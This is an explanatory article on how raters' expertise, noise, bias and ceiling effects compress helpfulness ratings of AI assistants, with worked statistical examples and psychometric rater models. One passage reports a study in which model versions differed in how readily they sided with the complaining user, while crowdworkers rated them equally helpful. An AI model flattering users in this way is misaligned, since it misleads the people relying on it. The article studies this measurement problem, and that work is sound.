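# Rater expertise and compressed helpfulness ratings of AI assistants

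## Helpfulness ratings and the people who give them

Helpfulness ratings are scores that people give an AI assistant, or one of its responses, for how useful the help was. Developers use them to train assistants, operators of public leaderboards use them to rank models, and researchers cite them as evidence that a product serves its users. Raters vary widely in how much they know about the tasks they judge. Those who know little often give a strong assistant and a weak one similar scores, while experts tend to score the two further apart. Ratings are compressed when the gap between two assistants' average ratings is smaller than their difference in quality warrants. Some novices still distinguish assistants well, and some experts rate them alike because they needed no help to begin with.

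In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians sort answers to medical questions by GPT-3, an early large language model, into a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy group. Members of the public, without knowing which group an answer came from, rated the accurate answers 4.26 for trustworthiness and the inaccurate ones 4.06, on a scale of 1 to 5. If the two groups had come from different chatbots, the more accurate chatbot would have scored only a fifth of a point higher. The comparison is only suggestive, because a single model wrote both groups of answers and the published significance tests compared each group with doctors' answers, not with the other group.

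### Scores and choices

Most ratings come in one of two formats. The first, the Likert rating, is a score on a short ordered scale. Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, asked the users of a workplace assistant how helpful its responses were, from 1 for "not helpful at all" to 5 for "very helpful". The format is quick and gives a roughly absolute measure, so an average of 1.5 is poor regardless of how other assistants score. But each rater decides for themselves what a 3 means, so two people who agree about everything in a response can still give it different scores. Researchers also use scales of different lengths, so a gap of 0.2 does not mean the same thing in every study.

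A pairwise preference is a judgment of which of two responses is better, sometimes with a rating of how much better. Raters don't need their own standard for a good response, because they compare the two responses with each other. But the preference doesn't show how good either response is, since a rater could prefer A to B when both are excellent or when both are useless.

Siyan and colleagues used both scores and pairwise choices to compare two versions of an assistant, a standard one and one that adapted its answers to the user's level of knowledge. After a timed exam, 13 people gave the standard version an average helpfulness score of 2.84 and the adapted version 3.08. Later, four of the novices compared pairs of responses without time pressure and chose the adapted version as more helpful 78.6% of the time, which fits 11 choices out of 14. The difference may be easier to detect with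 choices than with scores, but the time pressure and the group of raters also changed, and 14 choices by four people are very few.

To get from choices to a score for each model, analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of A and B, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. P depends only on the difference between the scores. If they are equal, P is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, P is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, P is about 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the score difference from a preference share. A share of 78.6% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.786/0.214), about 1.3. With many models, the analyst looks for the scores that make all the recorded choices most probable. This puts models on one scale even if no rater compared them directly. If A beats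 B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, A is 2 points above C, and the predicted share for A against C is 88%.

The formula contains a score for each model but no term for the rater, so a cardiologist's vote on a question about heart drugs counts as much as anyone else's. The scores reflect how consistently raters prefer one response, not how much better it is. A trivial difference therefore produces a huge gap in scores if every rater notices it, while a dangerous error that no rater notices produces no gap.

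### Who the raters are

Raters come from three pools. One is users, who bring their own tasks. They know better than anyone what they wanted, but the people who analyze their votes may know very little about them. Arena, a company whose website lets the public compare models, reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Voters are self-selected twice, since they choose to use the site and then choose whether to vote.

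Researchers pay crowdworkers, usually through an online platform, to judge responses to other people's requests. Shekar and colleagues asked their participants to imagine themselves as the patient. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) showed 94 crowdworkers a stranger's post about a personal difficulty and three possible replies. Such raters have no personal stake in the answer, and the usual entry requirements, such as a near-perfect approval rate and participation in a hundred earlier studies, select for conscientious survey-takers rather than for subject knowledge.

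Domain experts are people with training or long practice in the relevant field, like the four physicians who sorted the GPT-3 answers. They are scarce and cost more. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimated that having specialists code 41 research papers cost about 6,300 euros in staff time.

The pools are only a rough guide to expertise, since a nurse may ask about nursing or about car insurance. Siyan and colleagues had to record expertise separately for each area of a single software product, because one person could easily be an expert in one area and a novice in another.

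"Expertise" can mean at least three things, but the one that matters most here is knowledge of the task.

Familiarity with AI tools is different from expertise in a subject, and somebody who talks to chatbots all day may know nothing about tax law. Such experience also doesn't obviously make someone a more independent judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 crowdworkers one of six models to use, after a page that described the model accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker. The description shifted people's impressions, and part of the shift remained after they had used the model for three tasks. Frequent chatbot users and people comfortable with chatbots were no less swayed than the rest, as far as a sample of that size can show.

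Raters can also be trained in how to rate, through instructions, practice items and discussion of hard cases. Kunilovskaya and colleagues illustrate why knowledge of a field does not replace this training. Their annotators were professors, postdoctoral researchers and students, who labelled papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They still needed pilot rounds and long discussions to settle what the categories meant, and even then two annotators working independently agreed on only 79.2% of the labels. Training in rating does not replace knowledge of a field either, since a crowdworker can learn a rubric thoroughly without learning any medicine.

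### What papers disclose about their raters

Readers depend on a paper to disclose what kind of expertise is behind its ratings. The labels just mentioned were the test set for a much larger audit of these disclosures. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main conferences and journals of computational linguistics. The model matched the agreed human labels about as often as two human annotators matched each other. The papers said how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks and said something about their expertise for 86.5%. They mentioned the annotators' training for only 18.7% of the tasks, their language proficiency for 24.0%, and their guidelines for 34.1%.

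Readers can usually find out which pool the raters came from, but seldom whether they were trained to rate. Reporting raters' familiarity with AI tools is not one of the audit's requirements for every paper. A paper can also meet the expertise requirement by stating that its raters had no expertise, so the figure for expertise is less reassuring than it looks.

The true reporting rates are probably lower. The team found its papers by searching for terms like "human evaluation", which favors work that emphasizes its annotation, and it warns that the rates may be optimistic for that reason. Papers that use people to evaluate a model's output, where reporting matters most for AI assistants, disclosed less than papers that use people to build a dataset, and the gap lasted through the whole period. A reporting checklist that conferences introduced in 2022 brought no substantial immediate improvement.

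### What the ratings are for

Training is the most far-reaching use of helpfulness ratings. Raters choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers use the choices to fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They adjust the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, with the network's numbers in place of s_A and s_B, assigns a high probability to the choices raters made. To do this, they minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the comparisons. The assistant then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning procedure shifts the assistant toward responses that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People never see most of the responses that the reward model scores. If raters could not detect a certain kind of error, their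 choices contain no information about it, and the reward model cannot learn from them to penalize it.

*AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, points out that in comparison data, the two conversations a rater compares differ only in the assistant's last message. The rater therefore judges that message without seeing where it leads. This would not work in Minecraft, where more than half of the assistant's actions are movements and a rater can't tell whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Single messages are easier to judge in chat, but a rater may still prefer a confident answer to a clarifying question that would save an hour later.

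Leaderboards are the most visible use of these ratings. On Arena's site, formerly LMArena, two anonymous models answer the same prompt side by side and the user votes for the better response. Arena's *FAQ* says the company ranks models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, and compares the method to chess's Elo ratings. Scores near the top can be very close. For the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed the top two models at 1527 and 1520, and the models in seventh to tenth place within 2 points of each other. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes, and the 24-point gap between first and seventh place means winning about 53%.

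These small margins have consequences. LMArena told its visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. Arena offers an expert leaderboard, but defines it by the prompts, which expert contributors wrote. An expert's question is a harder test for a model, but the person who votes on the answers may not be able to tell a right one from a wrong one.

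People also use ratings to support a claim that an assistant serves its users, inferring directly that it helped because users found it helpful. Siyan and colleagues report that their adapted assistant was more helpful based on the 0.24-point difference described above, though they call the results preliminary. *ExPerT* (2026) reports that people at different levels of self-assessed expertise gave a language model between 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7 for helpfulness and relevance, and suggests that they perceived its support in broadly the same way. That may well be right about perceptions, but it doesn't establish whether the support was equally good for all of them. Chi and colleagues caution against inferring too much from favorable ratings. Their crowdworkers found three versions of a model about equally helpful, although the versions differed in how readily they took the side of the person complaining.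 *AssistanceZero* has stronger evidence because it pairs its helpfulness scores with an outcome measure, the number of actions the assistant saved the player.

### Two reasons for similar ratings

If a group of people gives two assistants nearly the same score, the raters' level of expertise could explain it in two ways. Raters who lack expertise may be unable to tell that one assistant's answers are worse. Experts may see the difference, but it may matter less to them because they would have done the task well with either assistant, or with none.

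Two people can each rate a pair of assistants as equally helpful, one by mistake and the other accurately. Suppose two assistants answer a question about a tax deduction in equally fluent prose, but only one is right. A client who can't tell the difference scores them alike and, with the wrong answer, files a faulty return. An accountant comparing the answers side by side rates them far apart. But if asked how much each assistant helped with the day's work, the accountant may well score them alike too, and accurately, because the return would have been correct with either one.

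The experts in the study by Siyan and colleagues mostly used the assistant to check what they already knew. The researchers excluded three experts who finished the exam without consulting it, so the people who needed the assistant least had no influence on its average rating.

*I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of a chatbot that advises people on buying a computer, is harder to classify. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly across three versions of the chatbot, which could mean that they needed little help or that the versions were about equally good for them. But they rated one version more helpful than novices did. One novice who had used that version wanted more explanation of the technical terms. If that complaint was common, the experts rated it higher because they didn't need the missing explanations.

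Scores alone are not enough to determine which of the two explanations applies. The exact wording of the question helps, since the same person can answer "how good is this response?" and "how much did this help you?" differently. Task results help more. If novices rate two assistants the same but do worse with one, their ratings don't reflect a real difference in helpfulness, whereas if experts rate both the same and do equally well with them, their ratings may be accurate.

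## Compression, noise, ceiling effects and bias

Lack of expertise is only one of several things that can bring two assistants' average ratings close together. A simple model of a single rating helps to keep them apart:

score = baseline + sensitivity × true quality + bias + noise, cut off at the ends of the scale

True quality is how good the response really is for the task. It has no natural unit, so let one unit be the difference in quality that experts would score as one point on a scale of 1 to 5. This sets the experts' sensitivity to 1 for convenience, even though experts make mistakes too.

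The baseline is the rater's general level, which is higher for lenient raters than for strict ones. Sensitivity is how much the score changes when true quality changes by one unit, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0 scores good and bad answers alike. Bias is the part of the score that comes from something other than quality, such as length or the developer's reputation. Noise is the remaining variation, from misreading, mood or indecision between 3 and 4, and it averages to zero over many ratings.

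When the same person rates assistants A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives the gap (as long as neither score hits the end of the scale):

gap = sensitivity × (quality of A − quality of B) + (bias for A − bias for B) + (noise for A − noise for B)

When the same people rate assistants A and B, differences in how generously they score cancel out of the comparison. In *Too Late to Prune*, a 2026 study of how teams use generative AI in creative decisions, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but each rater scored all 148 submissions, so these differences didn't affect the comparison between teams. If different people rate A and B, their baselines don't cancel. Random assignment turns the leftover difference into noise. If people choose their own assistant, the difference can become a bias, because one assistant may attract more generous users.

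### A worked example

Suppose experts give a strong assistant 4.4 on average and a weak one 2.8, a gap of 1.6. In a pool of novices, 40% give the same scores as the experts, and the other 60% see no difference and give both assistants 3.6. The pool's averages are then 0.4 × 4.4 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 3.92 for the strong assistant and 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 3.28 for the weak one, so the gap shrinks to 0.64.

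Each novice in the pool has a sensitivity of either 1 or 0, but this mixture isn't visible from the pool's average sensitivity of 0.4.

A smaller gap is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, a study with separate raters for each assistant needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

raters per assistant, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. With an SD of 1, that is about 7 experts per assistant, or about 39 novices. (The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact t-test needs about one more in each case.) The number of raters grows with the inverse square of the gap, so shrinking the gap to 0.4 of its size multiplies the number by 6.25.

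### Why noise preserves the order and bias can reverse it

Compression of this kind costs money, but enough novices will still find the better assistant. Suppose two answers differ only in quality, the rater's sensitivity is above zero, and the noise has the same distribution for both. If the same noise value, say −0.7, is added to both scores, the better answer still scores higher before any rounding or cutoff. Rounding to a whole number or cutting off at 5 may turn its lead into a tie but never into a deficit. This holds for every noise value, so the better answer's average rating is never lower.

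With a small sample, the assistants can still be ranked in the wrong order. In the example, the weak assistant has about a 12% chance of getting the higher average with 7 novices per assistant, and about a 0.25% chance with 39.

Adding raters doesn't reduce bias. Suppose the weak assistant writes longer answers, and novices add 0.8 points for the extra length. The expected gap is now 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16, so the weak assistant gets the higher average rating. More raters make this wrong result more likely, and with a thousand per assistant the study would almost certainly reach it with high confidence. Experts with the same preference for length would still rank the assistants correctly, since their gap would be 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. Low sensitivity therefore matters even when it doesn't change the order by itself, because it leaves a smaller gap for bias to reverse.

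The weak point in the argument about noise is its assumption that both assistants' scores are equally noisy. Suppose raters without noise would give A 4.8 and B 4.6. If A's answers are technical and raters' scores for them vary with an SD of 1, while B's scores don't vary at all, the limit at 5 removes most of A's upward errors and keeps the downward ones. A's average drops to about 4.5, below B's. Averaging scores also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as that from 4 to 5, which nobody has established for helpfulness. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) warn that treating ordered categories as measurements in equal units can lead to serious errors. They recommend ordinal models, which estimate where the boundaries between the scores lie.

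### Guessing, scale habits and ceilings

Very different groups of raters could have produced the gap of 0.64. Every case in the table uses the 1.6 points that experts see as the true difference and omits ordinary noise.

| Rater pool | Strong | Weak | Gap | If the same people rate the same answers again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% see no difference and give both 3.6 | 3.92 | 3.28 | 0.64 | Their scores stay the same |
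| 60% pick a score at random | 3.56 | 2.92 | 0.64 | The guessers' scores change |
| Everyone sees the difference but stays close to 3 | 3.56 | 2.92 | 0.64 | Scores stay the same, in the right order |
| Everyone sees the difference but adds 1.56 points, up to a maximum of 5 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 0.64 | Scores stay the same, with the strong assistant at the limit |

Random guessing adds noise to individual ratings and also shrinks the expected gap between two assistants' average ratings. Someone who picks evenly from 1 to 5 gives every assistant an average of 3. If a share g of the pool guesses, the expected gap is (1 − g) times the gap among the other raters. Guessing therefore has the same effect as low sensitivity, and recruiting more guessers doesn't restore the gap.

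Raters who avoid the ends of the scale know which assistant is better, but their averages match the guessers' to the second decimal. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, call this avoidance central tendency or centrality. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and they warn that this habit hides real differences in performance. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier findings that scores from language models acting as judges also bunch toward the center of the scale.

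When the same people rate both assistants, leniency doesn't distort the comparison unless scores reach the top of the scale. If the experts in the example became one point more generous, their 2.8 would rise to 3.8, but their 4.4 could rise only to 5, and the gap would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. This is a ceiling effect. An easy task can cause one even without leniency, because an expert who finds both answers good enough for a 5 cannot record that one is better. If the two answers are equally good, the equal scores are accurate rather than compressed.

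It can be hard to tell why ratings cluster near the top of a scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early work on training models to summarize. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most rarely used the lower scores and often gave a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish leave open whether the summaries were that good or the raters could not tell the levels apart.

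### Repeated ratings and planted answers

The simplest check for noise is to show raters some of the same answers twice without telling them. Half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores estimates the variance of their noise. This quickly identifies raters who are guessing, but it can miss those who see no difference between answers, because their scores may be perfectly consistent.

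For that, the researcher needs answers of known quality. One method is to take a correct answer and make a copy with a serious error in it, keeping the length and tone the same. The two versions then differ in quality but not in the features that commonly cause bias, so the gap between them estimates sensitivity directly. Adding a long and a short version of each answer makes it possible to estimate bias as well. Suppose novices give these average scores:

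| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | 3.6 | 4.1 |

These novice raters score correct answers 0.4 points higher than wrong ones and long answers 0.5 points higher than short ones, so they rate a long wrong answer above a short correct one. If experts score the same correct and wrong versions 1.6 points apart, the novices' sensitivity to correctness is 0.25 times that of the experts.

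Planted answers can also help distinguish raters who score cautiously from those who can't tell good answers from bad, if each rater also makes some direct choices between answers. A cautious rater who gives the correct answer a 4 and the wrong one a 3 will still choose the correct one nearly every time, while a rater who can't tell them apart will choose it about half the time, however much of the scale they use. The best way to prevent ceiling effects is to include tasks hard enough that experts don't give every answer top marks.

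Planting works less well for open-ended help, where no one can be sure which of two careful pieces of advice is better. Researchers then have to estimate quality from the ratings themselves.

### Rater models from psychometrics

Examination boards have long faced this problem with essays. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for tests, treats quality as a hidden variable and estimates it together with the traits of the raters. Its most common version for ratings is the many-facet Rasch model:

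log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives, for example, a 4 rather than a 3. For an answer of the same quality, a rater whose severity is higher by 1 has these odds divided by e, about 2.7. The threshold measures how much harder it is to reach one score than the score below it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater their own thresholds, so their model can also describe how each rater uses the scale. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives middle scores over a wide range of quality. One of the fifteen raters stood out in this way.

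Their adjustment changed the ranking of the summarizers. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of the models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. The raters who scored one of these two had been unusually severe and had kept to the middle of the scale. The result is a good reason to check who rated what, but it is weak evidence about the models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call the work a proof of concept, could not estimate a joint statistical model that included the summarizers, so they fitted a separate one for each, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point.

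The Rasch formula has no term for a rater's sensitivity to quality, so a one-unit improvement raises every rater's log-odds of giving the higher score by the same amount, whether or not the rater knows the subject. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the assumption of equally consistent raters may be unrealistic. In their model, and in the earlier generalized models it extends, a discrimination parameter multiplies the difference between quality and the other terms. If one answer is 2 units better than another, its odds of getting the higher score are e² (about 7.4) times the other answer's when the rater has a discrimination of 1, but only about 2.2 times when the rater has a discrimination of 0.4.

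Discrimination measures how much quality moves the score relative to noise, so it differs slightly from sensitivity in the rating model. A cautious rater who reliably gives bad answers a 3 and good ones a 4 has low sensitivity in points but high discrimination, and the caution shows up in the thresholds. A novice who can't tell good answers from bad has low discrimination even if their scores run from 1 to 5.

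Mignemi and colleagues also allow discrimination to change during a session, as raters learn or tire, and allow the previous item to affect the score of the next one. They applied the model to ratings of smells and of clinical performance. The mathematics isn't limited to those uses, and a crowdworker may well give the fiftieth chatbot answer less attention than the first.

Rasch's followers object on principle to the extra parameter. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that they keep the model fixed and treat poor fit as information about the raters or the questions. An insensitive rater's scores would then fit the model badly. That is sensible for an examination board that wants to retrain or dismiss such raters. For comparing novices with experts, measuring the difference in their sensitivity seems more useful than flagging poor fit.

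Sachdeva and Boudol also show how a rater model can estimate bias. They had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness, on a scale that human ratings had already fixed. They then added a term to the rater model for each combination of language model and targeted group. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant, and every language model judged comments about Muslims to be hateful more readily than the rest of its ratings would predict. A study of helpfulness could use the same kind of term for long answers or famous developers, but it would need quality estimates from a source without the same bias. If every rater overvalues length, the rater model's estimates of quality will include the effect of length.

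These models usually assume that all raters are judging the same thing. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* drops that assumption for judgments of racism, sorting annotators into groups with similar perspectives and estimating a separate scale for each. Novices who value reassurance and experts who value accuracy might need separate scales too. If so, a novice's low sensitivity to accuracy would reflect different priorities as much as a failure to notice errors.

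Tasks also differ. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds three properties of each item to a model of rater error: how difficult it is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. On dental X-rays and on judgments about whether one sentence implies another, the new model passed tests of fit that a standard model without these properties failed. Similarly, a request for a birthday greeting may not separate two assistants, whoever rates them.

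A statistical model can separate a rater's harshness from an answer's quality only if other people have rated the same answer, or if a chain of shared answers connects the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish mention three to five raters per output as an example of adequate replication, but stress that replication without this overlap is not enough. A public site where each visitor writes their own prompt and votes once provides almost no overlap.

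### Reliability and attenuated correlations

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = variance due to quality / (variance due to quality + variance due to noise)

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimated the reliability of seven language models that rated responses for helpfulness, using several slightly reworded prompts. Reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.86, and three of the seven models fell below 0.7, the conventional minimum. When the models rated how natural a dialogue response was, changing from a three-point to a five-point scale raised the range of reliabilities from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise reliability further.

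Low reliability can result from either noise or low sensitivity, so it isn't enough to identify the problem. Suppose the variance of true quality is 1.5 and the variance of the noise is 1. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 has a reliability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. At a sensitivity of 0.4, the variance due to quality is multiplied by 0.4², which reduces it to 0.24, and reliability falls to 0.19 with no increase in noise. Averaging over many raters raises reliability in both cases, but it doesn't restore the rating gaps that low sensitivity compresses. Research on expertise uses a ratio related to reliability, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, to identify experts.

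Agreement between raters is even harder to interpret. The four raters in *Too Late to Prune* had a Krippendorff's alpha close to zero, which normally means agreement no better than chance, yet their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Unlike correlation, alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement. High agreement can mislead too. Sachdeva and Boudol found an alpha of 0.758 among their nine models on a question about violence, although the thresholds were out of order, a sign that the answer options did not work as a proper scale. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* concludes that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy.

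Noise also weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If novices' ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a measure of correctness has a reliability of 0.8, and the two would correlate at 0.8 without noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.51. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the 0.8. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If two groups of raters both favor long answers, the correlation between their ratings will be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

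The formula can help rule out noise as an explanation. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts, five crowdworkers and 17 language models. The quality estimates from the people and from the models correlated at only 0.37. Their reliabilities were 0.859 and 0.948, so correcting for noise raises the correlation only to about 0.41. For the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight people but 0.69 with the experts alone. The crowdworkers seem to have scored the summaries by a different standard from the experts, not just more noisily, unless the reliabilities are too high. They may be, because a rater's general impression of a summary can make their scores for its separate qualities look more consistent than they are.

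Attenuation can also make raters look compressed when they aren't. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and a language model scored how biased a chatbot's answers were. People's average scores rose with the model's but covered a narrower range, higher than the model's at the low end and lower at the high end. People may be less sensitive than the model, but some of the model's extreme scores will also be errors, and people who judge those answers correctly will score them closer to the middle. Sorting the answers by the human scores instead could make the model look compressed. Planted answers avoid this problem because their order doesn't depend on either rater.

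### When a difference is not significant

A study can find no significant difference between assistants' ratings even when one assistant is better. Studies often report such results, and readers take them to mean that the assistants were about equally good. In the worked example, experts rate two assistants 1.6 points apart, but a study with 7 novices per assistant has only about a 22% chance of finding a significant difference. For the same reason, the experts' similar ratings in the laptop-advice study described earlier may not mean that the assistants were about equally good.

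Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for such cases. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the smallest effect size of interest. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The two assistants count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen limits.

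Suppose the equivalence limits are ±0.5 points, the SD is 1, and the observed gap is 0.2. With 7 raters per assistant, the interval runs from about −0.68 to 1.08, which establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. With 100, it runs from −0.03 to 0.43, so the ratings are equivalent and the gap is still not significant. With 400, it runs from 0.08 to 0.32, so the gap is significant but still too small to matter, a combination that Tomek and colleagues also describe.

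Assistants with equivalent ratings may still differ in quality, however. If a pool of novices has a sensitivity of 0.4, a half-point difference in their ratings corresponds to 1.25 points on the experts' scale. To rule out a difference of half a point on the experts' scale, the researcher would have to narrow the equivalence limits for the novices' ratings to 0.2 points. If the assistants are equal, the researcher would need about 69 experts or about 429 novices per assistant for an 80% chance of ruling out that difference. If the novices can't see the difference at all, adding more of them won't help.

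## Expertise as the ability to tell good from bad

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed identifying expert raters by their judgments rather than by the usual degrees, job titles or years of practice. On their account, experts respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to similar cases (consistency). Either property is easy to achieve alone, but only someone who reads the cases accurately can achieve both. A doctor who prescribes the same drug to every patient is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate, while one who prescribes at random gives varied answers but is inconsistent, because the same patient could get a different drug each time.

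The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index divides discrimination by inconsistency. (The statistician William Cochran had earlier suggested a similar ratio for comparing scales of measurement.) For numerical ratings, researchers usually take both quantities from an analysis of variance. If a rater scores each of k responses m times, then

discrimination = m × Σ(average for a response − overall average)² / (k − 1)

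inconsistency = Σ(score − average for that response)² / (k × (m − 1))

Suppose an expert and a novice each rate three responses twice:

| | Good response | Middling response | Poor response | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 4.50 | 0.33 | 13.5 |
| Novice | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The expert's averages are 4.5, 3 and 1.5, and the overall average is 3, so discrimination is 2 × (1.5² + 0² + 1.5²)/2 = 4.5. For two of the three responses, the expert's two scores are one point apart. Each of these pairs adds 0.5 to the sum of squares, so inconsistency is 1/3. The novice's inconsistency is also 1/3, so the difference between the expert's ratio of 13.5 and the novice's 0.5 comes entirely from discrimination. A large number of scores unrelated to the responses would give a ratio of about 1. Six scores are far too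 few for a real assessment.

Like the discrimination parameter in the rater models described earlier, the index falls with noise but not with cautious use of the scale. If the expert moved every score halfway toward 3, both quantities would fall to a quarter of their original values and the ratio would stay at 13.5.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation does not use the right answers. Someone who gave the good response 1 and 2, the middling one 3 and 3, and the poor one 5 and 4, perhaps because the poor one was the longest, would also get 13.5. Weiss and Shanteau accept this and treat a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. In tasks with known answers, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting, people with a higher index have tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was only moderate.

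### Pilots, law professors and business experts

*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009) used the index to test whether flying experience makes people better judges of dangerous weather. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in a series of scenarios. Flight experience was unrelated to scores on the index, and the three groups' scores didn't differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

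The researchers then changed the procedure so that participants would rely less on memory, and ran it again with only qualified pilots. This time flight experience was related to the index. The change makes sense, because a person who remembers giving a scenario a 4 can look consistent by repeating the 4 without judging anything. Pauley and colleagues took the new result as a sign that the adapted procedure was more valid. That reasoning is a little circular, because a measure considered valid for tracking flying time can't also be independent evidence that flying time produces expertise. Memory would be a problem for chatbot ratings too, since people may well recognize an answer they scored ten minutes ago.

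One person's scores also can't show whether colleagues share their standard. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) looked at this with sixteen American contract law professors. The professors wrote short answers to questions students might ask in office hours. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons that also included answers from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with human ones. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers more often than not, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%.

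When several professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on the content of cases and statutes, and 65% on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard, because they agreed substantially more often than a common preference for AI answers would produce.

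A rough calculation suggests that the professors' agreement is better evidence that they can tell good answers from bad on policy questions than on hypotheticals. Gemini won 74.24% of its comparisons on hypotheticals. Two professors who each picked Gemini with that probability, regardless of what the answers contained, would agree 0.7424² + 0.2576² of the time, or about 62%. The professors actually agreed only three percentage points more often. For policy questions, the same calculation gives at most 65%, twelve points below the observed rate. Some of the agreement may also come from a shared taste in presentation. Longer answers won more often, although length and other features of the text didn't account for all of the AI systems' lead.

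Judgments of business ideas seem to vary more from one expert to the next. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to product proposals based on patents. Before training, the model exactly matched 34% of one expert's scores and 2% of another's. After training on each expert's own scores, it matched between 22% and 46%. When the researchers edited the model to imitate an expert, adding that expert's description of their criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine. Perhaps the experts couldn't put into words how they judged the proposals. They also wrote the descriptions after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalizations.

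This is indirect evidence of disagreement, because a better model might have imitated all nine experts, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other. But it is a reason not to treat one expert's judgment as representative of a field. The disagreement among the experts who compared chatbot responses for the MultiPref dataset is another.

About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues present this as instability. Yet if we put those changes into the CWS formula, inconsistency comes to about 0.31, slightly less than that of the invented expert above. Experts can change most of their scores by a point and still discriminate well, provided that they score good and bad proposals several points apart. (The percentages would also fit as few as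 eight scores.)

### Dunning's flawed evaluator

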